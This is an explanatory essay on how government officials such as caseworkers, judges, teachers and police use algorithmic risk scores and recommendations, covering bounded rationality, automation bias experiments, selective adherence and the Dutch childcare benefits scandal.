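# How officials use algorithmic recommendations: bounded rationality and the design of human oversight in government

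## What does it mean to assume that officials use algorithms rationally?

Many government agencies now give their staff decision-support tools, which are computer systems that supply a score, a recommendation or a draft but leave the decision to the official. Courts, welfare offices and child protection services all use them. A child protection caseworker might have about ten minutes before the next referral to read a family's file, consider a risk score that software has computed from old records, and decide whether to open an investigation or close the case. The score may be wrong because the records are out of date or the family is unusual, and the agency relies on her to notice.

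This safeguard is usually called human oversight, meaning a person's power to judge and change an algorithm's output in an individual case. (Institutional oversight is the wider control that an agency, regulator or public body has over the whole decision process, before and after anyone adopts a tool.) Human oversight protects the family only if the caseworker uses the score sensibly. Statisticians can say quite exactly what sensible use would be, but scholars of public administration have doubted since the 1940s that anyone with a full caseload could manage it.

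A score is a prediction, say a 28% chance of serious harm, while a recommendation is the tool's explicit advice on what to do, such as "investigate". An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation.

### Why the official still decides

The caseworker is an example of what the political scientist Michael Lipsky, in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), called a street-level bureaucrat. Street-level bureaucrats, who include teachers, police officers, social workers and lower-court judges, deal with citizens directly and have wide discretion over benefits and punishments. Most people meet their government through these officials, and Lipsky argued that their decisions together amount to the government's policy.

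Lipsky also asked why discretion survives when so many reformers have tried to limit it. Some situations are too complicated for a written procedure. No police officer, for example, could carry instructions for every hostile encounter. Other situations call for a response to the particular person, since the public wants compassion from its agencies as well as impartiality. Discretion also helps officials think better of themselves. It lets clients believe that the official they are dealing with can help, which gives the welfare state some legitimacy. Adding rules does not necessarily reduce discretion. Lipsky describes welfare regulations that were so long, and revised so often, that staff could only apply them selectively.

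He thought society was unwilling to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". A decision-support tool is a compromise. Software estimates risk from records, a task that fits a format, and the official does the part of the job that requires looking at the family.

### The rational benchmark

The rational benchmark is the decision that best serves the stated goals, given all the information available and the tool's known accuracy. To reach it, a caseworker estimates the risk from the file, then adjusts her estimate to the recommendation by as much as the tool's record of accuracy warrants. Before acting, she checks further, for example by calling the school or visiting the home, if the answer could change her decision and is worth the time.

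Some invented numbers show the update. Take 1,000 families whose files look like the one on her desk, and suppose that in 100 of them a child is in serious danger, so that her prior view is 10%. The tool flags 70 of those 100 families, and it also flags 180 of the 900 safe ones. That makes 250 flags, of which 70 are correct, so a flag should move her from 10% to 28%. In symbols:

P(danger | flag) = (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.28

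If a family is not flagged, she should lower her estimate to 4%, because 30 of the 750 unflagged families are missed cases. Suppose also that the agency regards a missed child as four times as bad as a needless investigation. Investigating is then the better choice whenever the risk is above 20%. She should investigate the flagged families and close the other cases, unless a further check could move her estimate across that threshold.

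The calculation is easy, but a real caseworker may lack several of the inputs. For example, the result is correct only if the flag adds evidence she has not already counted. Suppose she put the risk at 10% because the file shows three earlier referrals, and the tool's score also relies heavily on earlier referrals. Among 1,000 families with that history, the tool might flag 50 of the 100 dangerous cases and 360 of the 900 safe ones. Only 50 of the 410 flagged cases, or about 12%, would then be dangerous, so she should close the case. If she uses the tool's published accuracy for all families, she still gets 28% and investigates.

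Economists call the mistake of counting shared evidence twice correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how much harm it can do. A perfectly rational person never expects to lose by seeing more information, because she can always ignore it, but someone who makes this mistake can end up worse off. In the model, when her information overlaps moderately with the tool's, a weak tool leaves her worse off than no tool. When the overlap is high, it is never best to show her the tool's advice, and either she or the tool should decide alone. A human and a tool can achieve complementarity, meaning they decide better together than either would alone, only when the advice is fairly new to the person receiving it.

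"Known accuracy" is a strong assumption too. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a rational decision-maker who does not know how closely the tool's output tracks the truth, and who wants a guarantee that using it will leave her better off than her own judgment. If she did know, any new information in the output would be of some use to her. Without that knowledge, in their simplest model, she has the guarantee only when

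γ < δ × n

where δ is the weakest association (strictly, covariance) between the tool's output and the truth that she thinks possible, γ is the strongest association she thinks possible between the tool's errors and her own, and n is the share of the variation in her own estimates that is noise. If she and the tool tend to err in opposite directions, γ is negative and the condition holds easily. If they go wrong on the same families, the tool has to be a good deal better, or she a good deal worse, before the guarantee comes back. So a caseworker who hesitates to use a tool of unknown quality may be perfectly rational.

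It is also hard to judge the caseworker from the outside. Researchers usually define appropriate reliance as accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Agencies hope for this, but a caseworker does not yet know which advice is right when she has to decide. In the first example above, she investigates 250 families and finds that 180 of them were safe. By the usual definition, she relied too much on the tool 180 times, even though each decision was the best one on the evidence she had.

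Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a way around this. They measure how often a person follows the tool when her first judgment differs from its recommendation, and compare that rate with the rate of a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They then divide her shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the tool too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. For example, if the ideal share is 60%, a caseworker might side with the tool in 60% of disagreements but choose the wrong ones. Telling her how accurate the tool is might eliminate the reliance loss, but it would do much less for somebody who cannot tell good advice from bad.

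### Simon's alternative

Herbert Simon pointed out in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that the benchmark is very demanding. A person has to know the possible outcomes of each action, put a value on every one, rank them all consistently and attach probabilities to them. Simon saw no evidence that people do this in situations of any complexity, or that they could.

Simon offered a simpler procedure, called satisficing, in which a person takes the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Someone selling a house, for example, decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. Offers arrive one at a time, so the seller cannot compare them all and pick the highest. When actions have several possible outcomes, a person can sort the outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, then search only until they find an action whose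 possible outcomes are all satisfactory. In the middle of a chess game, a sequence of sixteen moves allows about 10²⁴ legal variations, but in two positions that Simon tried, a search of this kind left fewer than 100 to examine. Satisficing is part of the wider idea of bounded rationality, which is purposeful choice under limits of time, attention, information and computing power.

In the 1955 model, once the chooser has found a satisfactory option, more information cannot improve the choice, because all satisfactory outcomes count the same. A caseworker who wants an acceptable reason to close a case, and finds it in a low score from a decision-support tool, therefore has no reason to ring the school. How well she reasons may matter less than what she counts as good enough. Simon (1978) called such standards aspiration levels and, in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business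 Organizations*, described them as rising in benign surroundings and falling in harsh ones. If he was right, a growing caseload would lower the standard of checking without anybody deciding to lower it.

In *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, Simon (1997) also argues that an organisation takes over part of each member's decision by defining the job, specifying who may decide what, and setting limits. He gives the example of an army major who fires no machine gun but has more influence on the battle than any one gunner, because the major determines where the gunner stands and what to aim for. *Bounded Rationality, Satisficing, Artificial Intelligence, and Decision‐Making in Public Organizations* (Schwarz, Christensen and Zhu, 2022) emphasises that an organisation can make up for some of its members' limits by supplying the premises of a decision (the facts and values a person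 takes as given), along with roles and operating procedures. A risk score is one such premise, so when it misleads a caseworker, part of the fault may lie with whoever chose the data, set the cut-off or decided that she should see the score before the file.

Agencies also often lack the clear "stated goals" that the benchmark assumes. In 1934–35 Simon studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the purpose of the programme, yet they quarrelled constantly over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have compared what an extra dollar achieved in each use. Simon concluded that they could not, because no one could measure it, and because one of them pictured a playground as a green space in a grey city and the other as a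 place where children play under adult guidance. The caseworker is in a similar position. The 20% line in the example came from an agency that had decided how much weight to give a missed child. An agency that has only told its staff to protect children and keep families together has not decided this, so two careful caseworkers can see the same 28% and make opposite decisions.

### Three explanations for the same behaviour

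Suppose a caseworker accepts a wrong recommendation after a ten-second look. She may have lacked the time, attention or information to do better, which is bounded rationality. Or her behaviour may be non-rational, meaning that it departs from the rational benchmark because of stereotype, identity, emotion or habit, and would do so even if she had all afternoon to decide. Selective adherence, in its usual form, is an example of non-rational behaviour. An official follows advice that fits her prior beliefs or stereotypes and discounts advice that does not.

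The remaining explanation is that the official is acting rationally in her own interests. If she closes a case despite a high score and the child dies, she will have to explain herself to an inquiry, but if she investigates a safe family because the score was high, she will probably face few consequences.

Simon paid too little attention to this last possibility. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) criticises *Administrative Behavior* for overstating how much people in organisations share a common purpose and for leaving out mixed motives and conflicts of interest. The criticism is mostly fair, although in the 1978 lecture Simon did acknowledge that self-interest and "power drives" can shape the goals officials adopt when their official goals are vague.

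Lipsky considered such conflicts central. Managers want results, while street-level workers want to get through the workload safely and keep their autonomy. Doctors at US Veterans Administration hospitals were allowed to treat only those outpatients who were about to be admitted. They put many patients in that category but admitted few of them. When the agency later allowed outpatient care, one hospital moved 51 patients from the old category to the new one. The doctors had understood the rule and had time to follow it, but they disagreed with it.

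A housing case in the same book shows how hard it can be to tell the explanations apart. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority tried to racially integrate its projects by requiring staff to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the most vacancies. The rule failed. Staff had far more applications than they could process properly. They also wanted to keep serving the elderly, poor white tenants they had always favoured, and did so by using emergency exceptions and misplacing files when it suited them. Overwork, group loyalty and a wish to keep control of assignments could each lead to this outcome, and the housing records alone could not show how much each contributed. The distinction matters because each cause needs a different remedy. Extra staff would help with the overwork but might not reduce the favouritism, and officials who are protecting themselves will continue until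 somebody changes what they are blamed for.

### Two readings of a mental shortcut

Even where limited resources are clearly the cause, psychologists disagree about whether the resulting behaviour is a fault. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who founded the heuristics and biases tradition, held that people judge by shortcuts that often work but sometimes produce large, predictable errors. One shortcut is to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Another leads people to neglect base rates. If told that the tool catches 70% of dangerous cases, many would assume that a flagged case has a 70% chance of being dangerous, when in the example the chance is 28%.

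Simon's 1955 paper dealt with the limits of the person choosing and left the environment to a sequel. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues start from the environment. Gigerenzer uses the term "ecological rationality" for the fit between a shortcut and the environment in which a person uses it. A caseworker who looks at three facts and ignores forty others is biased by the first account. By Gigerenzer's she may be doing well, because a rule that weighs all the facts can pick up chance patterns in past cases and then predict new cases less accurately than a shorter rule would. But a shortcut that fits one environment can fail in another, and a new tool changes the environment. Trusting the source that is usually right is sensible with an experienced colleague who says when she is unsure, but riskier with software that presents every score the same way, whether or not its data included a similar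 family.

These views lead to different practical advice. A designer who thinks judgment is the weak part will try to correct it, constrain it or do without it. Snow (2021) notes in *From satisficing to artificing* that researchers in the heuristics-and-biases tradition tend to favour replacing informal judgment with algorithms wherever possible. If the problem is instead the fit between judgment and its surroundings, the designer can change the surroundings by giving officials a short rule they can follow and question, prompt feedback on closed cases, and numbers in a form that people can work with. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that people solve problems like the one above far more often when they see counts of cases rather than percentages.

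The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Kahneman and Gary Klein, who thought well of intuition after studying it in fire commanders, agreed in 2009 that intuition deserves trust where the environment has stable patterns and the person gets enough feedback to learn them. Child protection seems to provide too little feedback, since a caseworker who wrongly closes a file may never hear of the mistake.

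### What caseworkers say they do

Snow interviewed 13 child-welfare practitioners at four sites in the United States and Britain about three tools, one based on fixed rules and two on machine learning. Researchers had already named two ways of misusing such tools. Automation bias is following a machine, or failing to act because it gave no alert, despite available evidence to the contrary. Algorithm aversion is discounting a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Snow added a third pattern, "artificing", in which people combine the tool's output with their own judgment and sometimes change their minds because of it.

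Nine of the 13 fitted that description, five ignored the tool and one deferred to it (two people showed more than one pattern). Those who combined the tool with their own judgment mostly knew what data it drew on, admitted that their judgment had gaps, and had some way of getting faults corrected. The rule-based tool's data were often stale. One user whom the agency had invited to help improve the data worked with the tool, while another who had complained repeatedly and seen no change ignored it. Some of those who ignored their tool wrongly believed that it could not take case notes into account, when both machine-learning systems did.

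This is close to what agencies hope for, but seven of the nine practitioners who combined tool and judgment also showed signs of bias when Snow gave them hypothetical cases. In one case, the tool rates a boy as low risk apart from poor school attendance. A week earlier, the office had closed an almost identical case, and that child turned out to be suffering abuse. Several practitioners said they would treat the boy's case with more caution. Snow attributes this to their vivid memory of the earlier case, and some did mention being worried, but she concedes that she cannot rule out Bayesian updating. A known miss on a near-identical case is evidence about the tool, though one case should shift the estimate only a little. Fear of repeating the mistake would also make practitioners more cautious.

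The only case of deference is just as ambiguous. Early in her interview, the practitioner said that flags would not guide her decision. Snow then described a child whom the practitioner knew and had no worries about, but who had five flags in the tool, and the practitioner said she would investigate at once. Snow suspects this was caution more than deference, and nobody in the study said they would close a case against their own judgment because of a low score. Still, within about an hour, the practitioner made a choice that contradicted what she had said about herself.

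That is a reason not to rely on the counts, as is the size of the sample. Two of the four sites had not yet begun to use their tool in daily work, so staff there could only describe how they imagined using it. At least one agency had also told its staff not to base decisions solely on the score, so they had learned to answer, "I use it alongside my own judgment." To find out how often officials defer, researchers have to vary the advice and record the decisions, as later experiments did.

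## Do officials defer to algorithms, or follow the advice they already agree with?

Researchers coined the term "automation bias" while studying aircraft cockpits. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes one of their experiments, in which 80 students flew simulated flights, half with a computer that monitored the instruments for them and half without. The computer was usually right, but when it failed, the students who had it did much worse than those who had no help.

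Scholars of public administration worry that a caseworker given a risk score will defer to it. Experiments with citizens, police officers, teachers and civil servants only partly support that worry. Most participants did not follow an algorithm's advice when they could see clear evidence against it. Some researchers conclude that officials instead follow advice they already agree with, but the evidence for this is also weaker than it first appears.

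### Errors in the cockpit

The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred on the screen while also watching for events, pressing a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into the red. For half of them, a monitoring aid announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right. Over eight flights the students met 100 events. The aid gave no alert for six of them, and it gave a wrong instruction six times.

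*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, distinguishes omission errors, in which people miss an event that an automated aid fails to announce, from commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the aid. Students with the aid missed the six unannounced events 41% of the time, while students without it missed the same events 3% of the time. In the six cases where the aid gave a wrong instruction, students with the aid followed it 65% of the time, even though a gauge or the map on the same screen contradicted it.

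In the 1999 article, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and students without it to about 84. The abstract says that the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, but this is true of the few events the aid missed, not of all 100. Agencies keep a human in charge to handle such failures.

On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught 81% of events when it caught 94%. But students who agreed more strongly that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. In a follow-up with 144 students, two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone.

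Professional pilots also made these errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. The pilots said on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

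It matters for government whether such people overlook contrary evidence or see it and disregard it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call the failure to consult available evidence weak automation bias. In the strong form, a person knows about the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. A student busy with a joystick could easily have made the weak kind of error. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. The caseworker with ten minutes per family faces much the same competition for her attention. She may be able to find evidence against a low score with one phone call, but nothing on her screen prompts her to make it.

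### Dismissing a teacher

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether the cockpit result also holds in government. Participants imagined sitting on the board of a secondary school, a role that Dutch volunteers fill in real life. Three teachers were finishing a trial year, and the board could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm had produced the score, and the other half that consultants had. Everyone read that the score was 95% accurate.

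The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, and in some versions she had the best. Participants who dismissed her therefore followed the score despite the other evidence. The table shows the share who did so.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2: 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
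| Study 3: 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In the two citizen samples together, 11.1% followed the algorithm and 10.5% followed the human experts, a difference that chance could easily produce. About four in five dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. The civil servants were clearly less willing to follow the algorithm than the human experts; their odds of following it were about half as high (odds ratio 0.54).

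Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the civil servants' reluctance mainly to timing. The survey went out weeks after the Dutch government fell over a childcare benefits scandal in which the tax authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. When asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, a third of all participants named that case. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the human experts, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. This supports the explanation, although civil servants who knew about the use of algorithms may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

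### What counts as bias in the Dutch studies

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc correctly report no evidence of automation bias as they define it, which is following an algorithm more than an equivalent human expert. This definition isolates the effect of the machine, which earlier courtroom experiments had not done because they compared algorithmic advice only with no advice. But it does not measure anyone against the rational benchmark, so a board that accepted every number it received, whatever the source, would show no bias.

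These participants did the opposite, which may have been a mistake. Suppose "95% accurate" means that the score identifies the weaker of two teachers 19 times in 20. If the personnel officer's errors are independent of the score's, a board member who only wants to keep the better teachers should side with the officer only if the officer is right more than 95% of the time. The task gave no accuracy figure for the officer. On those assumptions, most participants discounted a very good predictor in favour of a few sentences of unknown quality. In the citizen samples, they did so equally whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants, so they apparently distrusted the numerical score rather than the algorithm.

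There are sensible reasons to override the score, so the experiment can measure how often people do this but not how often they should. It isn't clear what 95% accuracy means for a score on a ten-point scale, and participants may not have believed the figure. Many people would also think it unfair to dismiss a well-regarded teacher because of a score that nobody can explain to her. The researchers based their scenario on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher whose employer dismissed her over an algorithmic score despite her good record. Most readers would blame the people who followed the score in that case.

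The task also made the conflict easy to notice, because both pieces of evidence sat side by side in a small table and participants had one decision to make and nothing else to attend to. It therefore tested only strong automation bias. The weak kind, in which people never look at the other evidence, had little chance to appear. Participants also had no experience of the tool being right, whereas pilots and nuclear operators have years of it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that deference could grow as officials get used to systems that perform well.

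The null result is less precise than one might expect with 1,509 participants, because few of them followed the score under either label. The pooled figures are compatible with odds of following the algorithm from 23% lower to 48% higher than the odds of following human experts.

### Advice on a scale

The school board had to accept the score or reject it. Officials can also shift their judgment partway toward a recommendation, and two experiments with professionals suggest that they do, somewhat more when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a person.

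Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, asked 1,019 Americans with experience in law enforcement or legal work to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another felony within two years. Participants then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The researchers attributed this estimate at random to an algorithm, to a judge with more than ten years' experience or to a survey of 286 people like the participant, but the estimate itself was the same. They measured how far people moved:

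weight of advice = |revised estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Someone who starts at 40%, sees advice of 60% and moves to 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. About four in five participants gave advice less weight than that, whatever its source. Participants gave the algorithm about 6% more weight than the judge, and the judge about 12% more than the survey. The difference between the algorithm and the judge is modest, and it cannot be distinguished from noise on a second measure, the distance between the final estimate and the advice.

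Many participants expressed doubts about algorithms but did not act on them when making their estimates. One changed every estimate to match the algorithm's, then wrote that algorithms are not very reliable about human behaviour. In further experiments, participants deciding on warrants relied on a facial recognition algorithm more than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants. For sentencing, they gave an algorithm's advice about as much weight as they gave a judge's, and were more willing to take advice from a prosecutor or an experienced probation officer. Whether professionals prefer an algorithm therefore depends a good deal on which human is the alternative. In the Dutch comparison the alternative was consultants, who may have been a weak one.

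The other experiment is closer to a test of oversight, because the advice was wrong and the professionals had the information they needed to recognise the error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. In the harsh version four were correct, so the fair mark was 8, and in the lenient version one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI system had, and measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

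When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' marks were an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they believed the 5 came from a colleague and 1.58 points if they believed it came from an AI. After adjusting for subject, region and teachers' characteristics, Goulas and his co-authors estimate the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of the average distance from the fair mark under the human label. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the first, although a joint test of the two versions did find that the label's effect differed between them.

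This is evidence of a strong kind of deference, because the teachers could see the checklist. But labelling the mark as an algorithm's explains only a small part of the failure. The original mark was wrong by three points, and teachers who thought a human colleague had given it still left nearly half of that error uncorrected. Most of the failure comes from starting with someone else's mark, and an agency would have the same problem if it replaced its software with a clerk.

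The explanation for the extra deference is less certain than the effect itself. Teachers rated the grader on ability, responsibility and other qualities after they had marked the work, so the ratings may partly justify a choice already made. Goulas and colleagues calculate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect in the harsh version, because a severe machine looks competent. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both versions, though by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh. These findings are hard to reconcile. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the teachers' low opinion of AI surprised her most, given that their distrust "didn't make them more vigilant."

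Expertise does not reliably make people more willing to follow an algorithm. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of what they had seen for themselves, so they counted shared evidence twice. On average, the predictions did not improve their performance.

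### Advice that fits a stereotype

Even if officials do not defer to algorithms in general, they may defer when the advice confirms what they already believe about a group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in their second and third experiments by varying the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. In half the cases she had a typical Dutch surname, and in the other half she was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes. The analysis covers only participants of Dutch descent.

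| Share who dismissed the lowest-scored teacher | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, score from an algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, score from human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, score from an algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, score from human experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Taking both kinds of advice together, 12.3% of the citizens dismissed El Amrani, the teacher with the Moroccan surname, and 8.6% dismissed the teacher with the Dutch one. This result is fragile, though scholars often cite it as proof that people follow algorithms selectively. The probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance is 4.2% counting only differences in the predicted direction, and 8.3% counting both directions, which is above the usual 5% limit. The researchers registered their prediction in advance, so the one-sided test is legitimate, but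 only 47 people dismissed El Amrani and 35 dismissed the other teacher. With about 14 fewer dismissals of El Amrani, the two rates would have been roughly equal.

Nearly all of the difference also came from participants who thought that human experts had produced the score. Among those given an algorithm's score, the name changed the result by one percentage point. This contrast could itself be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that algorithms protect against prejudice. But it also gives almost no direct evidence that people follow *algorithms* selectively.

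Another problem with the design is that El Amrani always had the lowest score, so no participant saw a teacher of that name with a good one. Some participants may have dismissed her because of her name and would have done so even without a score, which would be ordinary discrimination. To demonstrate selective adherence, researchers must show that the advice has more influence when it matches the stereotype.

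Among the civil servants, the effect reversed. They dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher in 5.0% of cases and the Dutch teacher in 8.3%, a difference that is statistically significant under the stricter two-sided test. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials alert to discrimination. They acknowledge that officials may instead have wanted to look unprejudiced, especially on a survey panel with links to the government. Under either explanation, the teacher's surname still influenced the officials' decisions.

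An American experiment does isolate the influence of the advice. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people online and asked each to estimate the risk that 25 real defendants would be arrested or miss their court date if released before trial. All participants saw the defendant's race, age, offence and record, and half also saw a score from a statistical model that did not use race. Because both groups judged the same defendants, Green and Chen could calculate how far the score moved the aided group's estimates from the unaided group's average. That average would already reflect any prejudice the two groups shared.

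When the risk score was higher than participants' unaided estimates, it raised their estimates 25.9% more strongly for black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to depart from the score in the direction of higher risk when the defendant was black. Their estimates were less accurate overall than the scores they were shown, so these departures did not improve on the model. More confident participants tended to perform worse.

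This is better evidence of selective adherence than the Dutch name effect, and it concerns an algorithm. But the participants were online workers who earned about $3.50 each and were not accountable for their decisions. Judges face different pressures, and only their actual overrides can show how they respond. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, also point to an effect that a study of estimates would miss. A judge has to weigh risk against other considerations, such as the defendant's liberty, and a risk score may lead her to give risk more weight even if her estimate of it hardly changes.

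### Advice that fits professional judgment

Some of officials' prior beliefs come from professional expertise rather than stereotypes. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested how Dutch police officers respond to advice that matches their professional intuition. The officers read about a burglary, a robbery at a cash machine and a stabbing, and for each they chose one of two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to establish which place most of them would choose. For instance, robbers who attack cash machines usually escape by motorway in fast cars, so officers would expect to wait near the motorway. In all, 124 officers completed 294 scenarios.

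Officers trusted the recommendation more when it matched the expected choice, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Adding a short explanation did not significantly change their trust. Officers were more likely to follow a recommendation the more they trusted it.

Selten and colleagues conclude that police officers trust and follow AI advice that confirms what they already thought. The direction of this effect is plausible, but it is smaller than the conclusion suggests. Officers whose recommendation did not match their own judgment still rated their trust at between 4.7 and 5 out of 7, well above the midpoint. None of the three hypotheses directly compares how often officers followed matching and mismatched advice. Combining the estimated effect of a mismatch on trust with that of trust on following the advice suggests that a mismatch lowers the odds of following it by only about 9%.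 The true effect could be larger, since a mismatch may also change an officer's choice without changing the trust rating.

It is also unclear whether the officers did anything wrong. A perfectly rational officer with good reason to believe that robbers take the motorway would have less confidence in a system that sends her elsewhere, just as she would in a new colleague who did so. Selten and colleagues call the behaviour confirmation bias, but establishing that would require knowing which place was right or how reliable the officers' experience was, and the scenarios had no correct answer. The experiment supports the more limited conclusion that officers may catch errors that clash with their experience but have little reason to question errors that fit it.

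### The childcare benefits scandal

The scandal that influenced the civil servants' answers also involved officials reviewing an algorithm's selections. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recount that the Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm, which relied partly on nationality, to select high-risk applications for childcare benefit. Tax officials then checked the selected applications by hand and could ask families for more information, so the process formally included the usual kind of human oversight.

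The officials did not correct the model's bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite the Dutch data protection authority's 2020 investigation and a press report of its ruling, according to which both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud. Many of these families had dual nationality, and families of Moroccan, Turkish and Dutch Antillean origin were prominent among those targeted. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and bankruptcies and family breakdowns followed. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

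Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat the scandal as an illustration of selective adherence, in which officials accepted the model's flags because the flags matched their own suspicions. That may be right, but other explanations also fit what they report. Officials could have treated every flagged family harshly, whatever its origin, while the model flagged a disproportionate number of families with foreign roots. Officials might also have discriminated independently of the model. To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare how officials treated flagged families of different origins, and how they treated similar families that the model had not flagged.

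Whether officials deferred to the model or already agreed with it made little difference to the families. When officials already suspect the people the model flags, their review catches few mistakes and can make the flags seem confirmed. Officials who investigate mostly flagged families will find irregularities mostly among those families, and may conclude that the model is accurate.

### When each pattern appears

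Deference and selective adherence lead to the same behaviour when the tool agrees with the official, so an agency can distinguish them only in cases where the two disagree. An agency that knows only that its staff accept 90% of recommendations cannot tell whether staff are deferring, following advice they already agreed with, or simply receiving good recommendations.

Most people override an algorithm when the disagreement is obvious and they must either accept or reject its advice. The Dutch citizens and civil servants did so even though they had read that the score was nearly always right. People are likely to defer when they have other work to do and must look for the contrary evidence themselves, as the students and pilots had to. They also defer partially when the advice is a number. Teachers and lawyers moved part of the way towards whatever figure they received, and in some conditions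 they moved slightly further when it came from a machine.

Officials can follow advice selectively only if they already have an opinion about the case. The police officers had one about escape routes, and Green and Chen's participants apparently had one about race. But the only experiment here on ethnic stereotypes among serving officials found the reverse of what selective adherence predicts. It ran in a month when everyone in the Dutch civil service would have been aware of the subject, and we can't safely assume that such vigilance lasts or holds up under a full caseload.

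The caseworker can expect to face all of these situations in a week. If she is worried about a family and the tool gives it a low score, she will probably investigate anyway. If a high score fits her idea of a dangerous home, she may not ask what produced it. The cockpit experiments suggest that her agency should also worry about a third family, which she may overlook because its low score gives her no reason to turn from her other work. None of these experiments followed officials through months of work with a tool that is usually right, so we can only guess how often they would miss such a family.

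## When officials override a recommendation, are their decisions better?

Human oversight is worthwhile only if officials override a tool in the right cases. Most of the experiments so far could not test this, because they used imaginary people, such as teachers and burglars, who had no real outcomes to check. Courts offer a better test. Many American judges see a risk score before they decide on bail or a sentence, they often override it, and public records show which defendants the police later arrested again.

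In the city with the most detailed evidence, most judges' overrides made their decisions worse, though a few judges seem to have improved on the algorithm. Judges in Virginia overrode a sentencing tool partly because they cared about something other than the outcome it predicted. US immigration officers almost never overrode their tool in a detainee's favour, even after their agency changed it to never recommend release.

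### Why the records mislead

Suppose a tool recommends releasing a defendant before trial and the judge jails him instead. Nobody can learn whether he would have fled or committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

Released defendants can be a poor guide to how jailed defendants with the same score would have behaved. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain that judges see things the tool does not, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. If a judge jailed someone for a good reason of this kind, that defendant was probably more dangerous than others with the same score. Assuming that he would have behaved like those who were released makes a wise override look pointless.

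Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe the omitted payoff problem, which arises when judges care about something that researchers have not measured. A judge who gives a high-risk teenager a short sentence may have underestimated the risk, or she may have judged it correctly but thought that a teenager deserved less punishment.

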